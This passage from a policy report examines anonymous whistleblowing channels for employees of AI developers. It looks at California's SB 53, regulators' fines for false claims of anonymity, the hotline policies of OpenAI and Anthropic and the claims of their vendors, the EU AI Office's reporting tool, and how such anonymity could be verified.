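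The Act also does not require anyone to verify that the process is anonymous. An earlier version would have made large developers hire independent auditors every year from 2030, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators removed those audits, which would have covered compliance with the company's safety protocol and so might not have reached the reporting channel anyway. The Act does require the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to definitions such as "frontier model", to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls within them.

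The penalties for a bad channel are small. LawAI puts the state's fine for breaking its whistleblower rules at up to $10,000 per violation. An employee can also sue, but she usually has to do so under her own name, even if her complaint is that the channel failed to hide her. The Act's larger penalty, up to $1 million, applies to large developers that break their own safety framework or make materially false or misleading statements about it or about how they manage catastrophic risk. A false claim about an anonymous hotline might therefore bring a much larger fine if the company had described the hotline in its framework. The Act excuses statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so Larkfield might avoid the penalty if it had sensibly relied on the vendor's word.

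California could still fill some of these gaps when it implements the law. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Good faith and reasonable cause

SB 53 sets different standards for using the anonymous process and for being protected from retaliation. To use the process, a covered employee must believe "in good faith" that the information shows a danger or a violation, meaning that the belief must be honest. To be protected, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" it, so the belief also needs a sensible basis.

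Suppose Tom overhears at lunch that a Larkfield model gave a tester working instructions for a biological weapon. He believes it and reports it through the form that evening without asking anyone. The Act allows this. But if Larkfield works out that he wrote the report and dismisses him, a court may decide that an overheard remark did not give him reasonable cause. He would then have no claim under the Act's rule against retaliation, as LawAI points out. California's general whistleblower law would not help him either, because it also requires reasonable cause.

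Anonymity is therefore the only protection for people in Tom's position, and it is the protection the Act does least to secure. They may still be good reporters. Someone who has seen one worrying message but lacks the access to find out more may be the first to notice a real danger, and the purpose of an investigation is to find out whether the suspicion is right.

Mara is in a stronger position because she heard at a meeting that Larkfield would ship the model with the test unfinished. If she sues, she first needs evidence that Larkfield knew or suspected she wrote the report, because it was unsigned. She also has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. Larkfield then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

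### Penalties for false claims of anonymity

Consumer-protection and data-protection authorities have punished companies for calling data anonymous when it was not. In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Avast, which sells antivirus software, had collected its users' browsing histories and sold them through a subsidiary, Jumpshot, to more than 100 other companies. Avast had told users that it would share their information only in anonymous and aggregate form. According to the FTC, the data included a unique identifier for each browser, the pages visited and the precise times, so buyers could trace individual people. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising.

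In April 2024, the Czech data protection authority fined Avast 351 million koruna (about €14 million) over the same business. It found that Avast had passed on data about some 100 million users and had misled them by calling the data anonymous, when at least some of the users could be re-identified.

Both authorities looked at what a recipient could do with the data, and neither accepted that removing names was enough. By that standard, a vendor that stored a lasting identifier for each reporter's browser could not call its reports anonymous just because the form had no field for a name. But the FTC's case was about consumers, and the same law less clearly covers what an employer tells its own staff about a hotline. A vendor that advertises anonymity to the public is closer to Avast's position.

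In April 2022, Italy's data protection authority fined a hospital in Perugia and the IT company that supplied its whistleblowing application €40,000 each. Among other failings, it found that badly configured systems recorded and stored the browsing data of people who used the application, so users, including potential whistleblowers, could be identified. The application was based on open-source software, but reading its code would not have revealed the problem. The inspectors found it because they could examine the systems around the application.

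These cases show that regulators can detect and punish false anonymity, but they imposed the penalties after the data had existed for some time. A fine mainly helps later reporters, by giving other vendors a reason to check their own systems, because it cannot restore anonymity that a reporter has already lost.

### The regulator as an observer

Mara may want to stay anonymous to the regulator as well. Its staff may know people at Larkfield, a court may order it to disclose her name, or it may share her report with a part of government she trusts less.

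Under SB 53, the Attorney General and the state's Office of Emergency Services may pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the reporter's confidentiality, but the annual summary of employees' reports that the Attorney General must produce from January 2027 has to leave out anything that would compromise that confidentiality. The Act also exempts employees' reports from public records requests.

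SB 53 lets covered employees use the California Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the state must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review of the call, so LawAI slightly overstates the case when it writes that the state's own channels have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. The confidentiality duty in the EU Directive lasts much longer, because it doesn't end with the initial review.

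Even an anonymised summary can narrow down where a report came from. If the Attorney General announces that employees of large developers made one report this year, and Larkfield is one of only two such developers, its executives have reason to look for the author.

Investigating a faulty channel can also expose reporters. If a regulator demands the vendor's server logs to find out whether the vendor recorded reporters, and it did, the regulator now has a list of them. The regulator can reduce this risk by first asking for the settings and a count of the stored IP addresses, and by sending its own test reports. If it needs the logs as evidence, it can have the vendor mask the addresses before handing them over.

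The table below shows what each party can check and whom the reporter must still trust. "Insider status" means proof that the unnamed reporter works at the company.

| Property | Reporter | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | **Evidence:** the written policy and any law behind it. **Trust:** everyone who holds her name, since she may never hear of a leak. | **Evidence:** access rights, contracts, and records of who opened the case. **Trust:** the people with access not to talk, and nobody to hold copies elsewhere. | **Evidence:** compelled records and sworn testimony, usually after a suspected leak. **Trust:** the company to hand over everything, and the regulator to protect her name. |
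| Anonymity | **Evidence:** what she typed, how she sent it, and what she knows about who else had the facts. **Trust:** relay operators, and her own judgment of what her colleagues know. | **Evidence:** server settings, retention settings and test reports. **Trust:** the vendor not to change the settings later, and readers not to recognise her from the text. | **Evidence:** records from the company, the vendor and the hosting company. **Trust:** those records to be complete, and the regulator not to use them to identify her. |
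| Unlinkability | **Evidence:** whether she used a new mailbox and avoided repeating herself. **Trust:** the operator not to match addresses or times. | **Evidence:** whether two test reports from one device share an identifier in the vendor's systems. **Trust:** recipients not to connect reports by their content. | **Evidence:** compelled records of any attempt to match reports. **Trust:** the regulator not to connect the reports it receives itself. |
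| Insider status | **Evidence:** she can test her proof of employment before sending it and see what it reveals. **Trust:** whoever issued the keys or credentials not to keep a way to trace her. | **Evidence:** how the issuer checks employment, and whether the list of keys matches the payroll. **Trust:** the issuer to keep following the procedure. | **Evidence:** the proof itself, and a compelled staff list to compare with the keys. **Trust:** the staff list to be honest. The report may still be false. |

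## What AI developers and hotline vendors claim

Larkfield's vendor states above its form that it keeps no logs of who submits a report. OpenAI, Anthropic and the firms that run their hotlines have published similar claims, which vary widely in quality. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what it promises to hide, from whom, and who can check whether it is true.

### OpenAI's Integrity Line

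OpenAI's staff can report anonymously, in speech or in writing, through the company's Integrity Line. In its Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) tells people who do this that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". OpenAI thus promises channel anonymity only with respect to itself. The promise does not cover the vendor that runs the line or any colleague who might recognise the author from the text.

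OpenAI might have no access to a reporter's metadata because the vendor never records them, or because the vendor records them and won't hand them over. If the records exist, a court order, a break-in or a renegotiated contract could expose the reporter later.

The promise can't extend to metadata on OpenAI's own systems. The policy links to the line through an internal shortcut and a public web address that contains the company's name. Such shortcuts normally pass through a company server, which can record who used them. On a work laptop, the IT department can usually see connections to the public address too. An employee who reads the sentence about metadata and clicks the shortcut on the same page may therefore leave a record with OpenAI, the observer that sentence is about. OpenAI could largely fix this by advising staff to use their own devices, away from the office network.

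Reports of misconduct carry a further risk because OpenAI's security team may lead the investigation. A security team can usually consult network logs, so it could compare the text of the report with a list of the laptops that connected to the line.

An auditor could test the claim by filing a report and then viewing it through OpenAI's account with the vendor, using the widest access that anyone at OpenAI has. The auditor would also need to read the contract to see whether OpenAI can request more information than the account displays. An employee can only rely on what OpenAI says.

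In the part of the policy on AI safety concerns, OpenAI also promises people who report anonymously that "we will respect your request for anonymity". It is unclear what this adds if OpenAI can't identify them, but it most sensibly means that the people handling a report won't try to work out who made it from the wording, the voice or their own knowledge of who knew what. Such a promise would be useful because the compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts in the subject, who are the people most likely to guess. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, it can withhold case details from these experts where necessary. But OpenAI doesn't expressly forbid its staff to guess, and nobody can verify in advance that they won't.

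How much confidentiality OpenAI gives people who sign their reports depends on where they work. Its main policy says names are shared on a "strict need-to-know basis", which is firmer than the "appropriate discretion" in the previous version (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI promises to ask for consent first only in the EU appendix, which applies only in member states where it has 50 or more employees. An engineer in San Francisco who signs a report could have her name shared with her manager without her consent if someone decided he needed to know it.

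AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policy in January 2026 and found important progress. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It also welcomed that the policy does not limit which employees may use the anonymous line for concerns under California's SB 53. This also helps keep the anonymity set large.

AIWI also listed what was missing. OpenAI doesn't commit in the policy to the monthly updates for reporters or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though it may provide them in practice. It offers no appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee, and no information about how it monitors the system or how well it works. AIWI counts OpenAI's promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days as an improvement, but these appear in its procedure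 for misconduct. For AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to follow up and to tell the reporter when the review is over.

AIWI based its assessment on the document and didn't test the line, so its praise is no evidence for the claim about metadata.

### Anthropic's two versions

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version, from December 2025. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned that officer. Staff could report anonymously through an outside platform.

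In that version, Anthropic made an unqualified promise of anonymity, using the words "cannot unmask the identity of any reporter". Taken literally, this was false for anyone who signed a report and for anyone like Larkfield's night technician, whose unsigned report could have come from only one person.

Anthropic gave its staff a revised version in February 2026 and later published it. The promise now covers only anonymous reports that arrive through the outside platform. This is an improvement because a platform could be built to make the narrower promise true, at least if "unmask" means identifying reporters through the channel and not from the text of their reports. An auditor could check the promise the same way as OpenAI's claim, from Anthropic's account with the vendor.

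The revision also presents email as the simplest way to report. Email can offer only confidentiality, and copies remain in the company's mail system, where administrators may be able to read them. Steering people towards email could weaken the anonymous route, because the few who still visit the platform would stand out more to anyone watching the network.

Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that the revision also lets employees ask informally about possible breaches. This should help people who aren't sure whether something counts as a breach, but anyone who asks under their own name will be the obvious suspect if an anonymous report on the same subject follows. They could avoid this by asking through the anonymous platform.

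In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists three channels for safety concerns and describes only the one for possible RSP breaches as anonymous. According to the hub, Anthropic uses a different document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Anthropic hasn't published its broader internal policy on breaches of the law and company rules. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the published texts how the company would protect someone who anonymously reported a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework.

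### What a hotline test could show

Anthropic's revised policy provides for periodic tests of the hotline and internal and external reviews. AIWI noted in December that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system, but had no details of what the company would measure.

The usual test of a hotline is to send a dummy report. This can show whether the form works, whether the report reaches the right officer, whether a reply reaches the mailbox, and how long the whole process takes. These checks are useful, but they don't test anonymity, because a hotline that recorded every visitor would also pass.

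To check anonymity, the testers have to look for traces of the sender. Anthropic can search its own network logs and its account with the vendor. It can't search the vendor's servers unless the vendor agrees, so external reviewers would need access to both companies.

A more demanding test would measure how often the company can identify a reporter. Suppose Anthropic recruits ten volunteers, and one of them, chosen in secret, files a harmless report in whatever way comes naturally. The security team then tries to name the author, using every record it has. It would be right one time in ten by guessing. If it is right in eight of 20 trials, something is revealing who filed the reports, because guessing would do that well in fewer than one in 2,000 sets of 20 trials.

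A good result would prove less, because a team that could really name the author a quarter of the time would still be right two or fewer times out of 20 in about 9% of trials. Guesswork would produce two correct answers on average. The volunteers' reports would also contain no dangerous secrets, so the exercise could reveal a leaky channel but not how easily colleagues would recognise the author of a real report from its contents.

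### The firms behind the hotlines

Anthropic identified its platform in the 2025 policy as EthicsPoint, a product of the American company NAVEX. OpenAI refers only to its Integrity Line, but the line's web address is on the site for EQS Integrity Line. The site's security page shows that this product belongs to EQS Group, a Munich-based compliance-software company. Meta's line has an address on the same site, according to links that the Future of Life Institute collected.

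Both vendors write mainly for their customers, compliance departments. Some of their claims about anonymity are technical statements about what their computers do, which someone with enough access could refute. Others are promises about how people will behave, which a customer could write into a contract and enforce. The rest are slogans that commit the vendor to nothing checkable.

On its product page *AI-powered whistleblowing and case management software*, last reviewed in May 2026, EQS mentions rivals that collect IP addresses and says "we don't log them at all". It also claims not to identify devices by their characteristics. In its *Frequently asked questions*, NAVEX similarly denies keeping "internal connection logs with IP addresses". These are the most valuable claims on either site because they are specific enough to be wrong. The table sorts them along with some of the vendors'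 other claims.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What it would hide, and from whom | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQS doesn't log IP addresses | Technical | The reporter's network address, from EQS and its customer | An auditor with access to the servers and the equipment in front of them |
| EQS "can at no time access" report data | Technical in form, but partly a promise about EQS's staff | The contents of a report, from EQS | An auditor. A customer could also make it a contract term |
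| EQS offers "True anonymity, not a policy statement" | Slogan | It names no observer | Nobody |
| NAVEX keeps no internal connection logs with IP addresses | Technical | The reporter's network address, from NAVEX and its customer | An auditor with access to NAVEX's systems |
| Recipients have training in keeping reports in the "utmost confidence", according to NAVEX's page | Promise about people, enforceable only if a contract or law backs it | The report and any name in it, from everyone else | A regulator, usually after a leak |
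| Encryption in WhistleB, another of its products, "guarantees technical anonymity", according to NAVEX | Slogan | Encryption hides what a message contains, not who sent it | Nobody |

EQS also describes its privacy protections as "independently verifiable — not a marketing claim". A reporter can't verify them, for the reasons that apply to any server. The independent check EQS mentions is a yearly audit by the accounting firm PwC under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts. According to EQS's security page, the audit covers how the company processes and protects personal data. If PwC checks that EQS keeps no IP logs, the audit supports the claim for the period it covers. EQS doesn't say on either page whether PwC checks this, so a customer would have to ask for the report.

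An auditor who took up the question would find several places to look on EQS's own pages:

- EQS promises "no metadata collection", but the same product page advertises case management that "captures rich metadata" and a timestamp for every action, including the receipt of a report. EQS presumably means that it collects no metadata about the reporter's device. But the time of receipt is exactly what a network administrator needs to match a report to a laptop.
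- A web application firewall blocks visitors whose traffic looks suspicious. A firewall normally has to see a visitor's address, so the auditor should check what it records and for how long.
- EQS keeps daily backups for several years. Unless it also removes old cases from these, the text of a report may outlive the investigation, and a later AI model may be better at recognising who wrote it.
- The software can transcribe, classify and summarise reports with AI. A server needs the readable text to do this, at least briefly, which is hard to square with the claim that EQS can never access report data. The claim may mean only that no employee can open a case.

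None of this shows that EQS is misleading anyone about IP addresses. Its older wording was more careful in one respect, because EQS said that its hosting servers store no IP addresses, locations or device details, which leaves open what other equipment might record. But EQS also said that a reporter's identity "cannot be traced by technical means", which no hotline vendor can promise while employers run the laptops and networks that people report from.

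NAVEX makes a similar leap when it concludes from the absence of connection logs that "no information linking your PC to EthicsPoint is available". That may be true of NAVEX's records, but the employer may have its own. NAVEX also suggests that anyone uncomfortable reporting from a work computer should use one elsewhere. This advice helps the reporter more than the statement about logs, because she can follow it without having to trust NAVEX's claims.

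### The European AI Office's tool

The European Commission, as a regulator, makes the same promise for the AI Office's channel. It promises that the tool's anonymous inbox gives reporters channel anonymity against the Office's own staff. For people who reveal their identity, it promises "a high standard of confidentiality" and says it has documented procedures for protecting them. This confidentiality promise is a claim about how staff will behave, and it covers disclosure to anyone outside the small team that receives reports.

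At the launch, the Commission went further. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reports that it guaranteed "the highest level" of confidentiality and data protection, and eucrim lists certified encryption among the safeguards. The guarantee is too vague to verify. An auditor could examine the encryption, but encryption can't stop the people who read the reports from talking.

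The European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside body that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, could use its legal powers to inspect the tool and ask the Commission and its contractor what they record. Reporters themselves can check only whether the Office meets its deadlines. According to AIWI, the Office commits to confirm receipt within seven days and to report the results of its investigation normally within three months, and at most within six.

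The contractor appears to be EQS again. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, links to the AI Office's tool on a domain named after Integrity Line. If the contractor is EQS, an OpenAI employee who reports first to the company and later to the AI Office will use the same firm's software both times. EQS can't connect the two reports if it records nothing about its visitors, but if it does record something, it would be better placed to connect them than OpenAI or the Office, which each receive only one.

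Someone who reports to the Commission because she distrusts her employer's hotline may not realise that both use the same vendor. Sharing a vendor is not improper, and a specialist may well run a safer service than the Commission could build, but the Commission could disclose the arrangement on its form.

### A survey scale for anonymity

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies about their whistleblowing policies for its safety index. In the survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) ran that summer, companies chose one of four descriptions of their policy, in ascending order:

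1. It does not provide for anonymous reporting.
2. It allows anonymous reporting but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity.
3. It allows anonymous reporting with specific technical measures, such as an "anonymous hotline" or an "encrypted system".
4. It allows anonymous reporting with technical protections and also promises confidentiality to people who report under their own names.

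xAI, which makes the Grok models, chose the lowest description in 2025, and OpenAI chose the highest. The 2026 survey used the same scale. OpenAI chose the highest description again, and so, it appears, did Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported no changes since the year before, Meta seems to have left the question unanswered, and xAI did not take part.

The scale records whether a company says it has technical measures, not what they hide or whether they work. In Saunders's bad example, AICorp's phone line reaches level 3 if AICorp calls it an "anonymous hotline", even though it goes to a single director who can recognise the caller's voice. It reaches level 4 if the director also promises to keep confidential the names of people who sign their reports. A form that encrypts every report but logs every visitor could score equally well.

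The scale also doesn't reflect improvements. Anthropic's broad promise of December 2025 and the narrower one that replaced it would both count as level 4. A channel that never collected names would have nothing to keep confidential, so it could score no higher than level 3, even though it might protect reporters better than any channel rated above it. This happens because the scale treats confidentiality as an addition to anonymity rather than as a different property that protects different people.

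The Future of Life Institute also scores each company from 0 to 10 on individual features, but these scores are hard to interpret. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each got 10 for anonymous two-way reporting. xAI got 5, a few months after telling the institute that its policy didn't provide for anonymous reporting. In July 2026, Anthropic kept its 10, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all dropped to 0. Mistral, a French developer, got 2, apparently for a sentence on its website about an anonymous channel.

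The institute gives a score of 0 where it finds no information, which may explain the zeros for Google, Meta and xAI. This can't explain OpenAI's zero, because OpenAI had described an anonymous line with two-way communication in the policy that the institute was scoring, and had chosen the top description in the same year's survey. The score looks like a mistake. A reader who relied on these numbers would conclude that OpenAI had abolished its anonymous line.

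The score closest to verification is for regular third-party audit and certification of the whistleblowing system. All nine companies got 0 for this in July 2026, as all eight had in the previous edition. These scores are compatible with PwC's audits of EQS, which examine the vendor's product and not how OpenAI or Meta uses it.

### Measured against the letter

The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees could report concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. The table compares this request with what the companies and the AI Office have described.

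| Channel | Who receives the report | Former staff | Anonymity promised | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | The compliance team, which may escalate it to a board committee | Explicitly protected only in the EU appendix | Yes: OpenAI can't access metadata | None announced for anonymity |
| Anthropic's line for RSP breaches | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | Protected, according to Anthropic's survey answers | Yes, for anonymous reports through the outside platform | Hotline tests and external reviews promised |
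| Google DeepMind | Recipients named in Google's Code of Conduct | No public policy | No public policy | None announced |
| Meta's planned channel for AI risks | An internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Protected, according to Meta's survey answers | Yes, if the reporter chooses | None announced |
| xAI, as of July 2025 | Human resources, or a public authority | Not protected | No | Nothing to verify |
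| The European AI Office's tool | A regulator | Open to people who learned of a problem through their work | Yes | Possible for the EU's data-protection supervisor |

Every company falls well short on who can receive reports. OpenAI told the institute that people could submit reports to a board member or committee and to an independent third party. But its published policy lists neither as a place to take a concern, unless the vendor counts as the third party. A safety concern reaches the board's committee only if the compliance team thinks this appropriate, so the team could bury it, as the director in Saunders's example could. OpenAI says staff are always free to go to a regulator without telling the company first. They would have to do so separately, and the Integrity Line would not hide their identity from the regulator.

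None of the company channels includes the independent organisation. OpenAI (2026) notes in its announcement of the policy that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, unless the law protects the disclosure. A technical organisation with no official role would often need such details to judge a concern. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, few of their colleagues are likely to risk a disclosure that the law might not protect.

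A more basic problem with Meta's plan is that all reports about AI risks would end up with, among others, the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for the models in question. He would have both a motive to identify the author and the knowledge to do it. The institute also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An arbitrator has barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, from disparaging it, and she faces $50,000 for each breach. Former employees may well have that dispute in mind when they decide whether to use a reporting channel, even though it isn't about one.

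Former staff can probably use more of these channels than the companies' promises suggest. OpenAI's line has a public address, and an Anthropic employee pointed out in 2024 that people could still reach its anonymous form after leaving. Former staff also have the practical advantage of no longer reporting from a work laptop. However, OpenAI has not clearly extended its ban on retaliation to former staff outside the EU, which may matter to someone who still holds equity or needs a reference.

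Anthropic has gone furthest on verification, because it has at least committed to tests and outside reviews. It could meet more of the demand for verifiability by having the reviewers examine the vendor's servers as well as its own, and by publishing what they tried and found. OpenAI could do the same for its claim about metadata, which is specific enough to test. Neither company would have to reveal anything about a real report.

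Until then, an employee can only approximate the process in the letter by combining existing channels herself. At OpenAI, she could send an unsigned report to the Integrity Line from her own device, and another to the AI Office if the concern falls under the AI Act. She would still have no independent organisation to turn to, and anyone who saw both reports might connect them.
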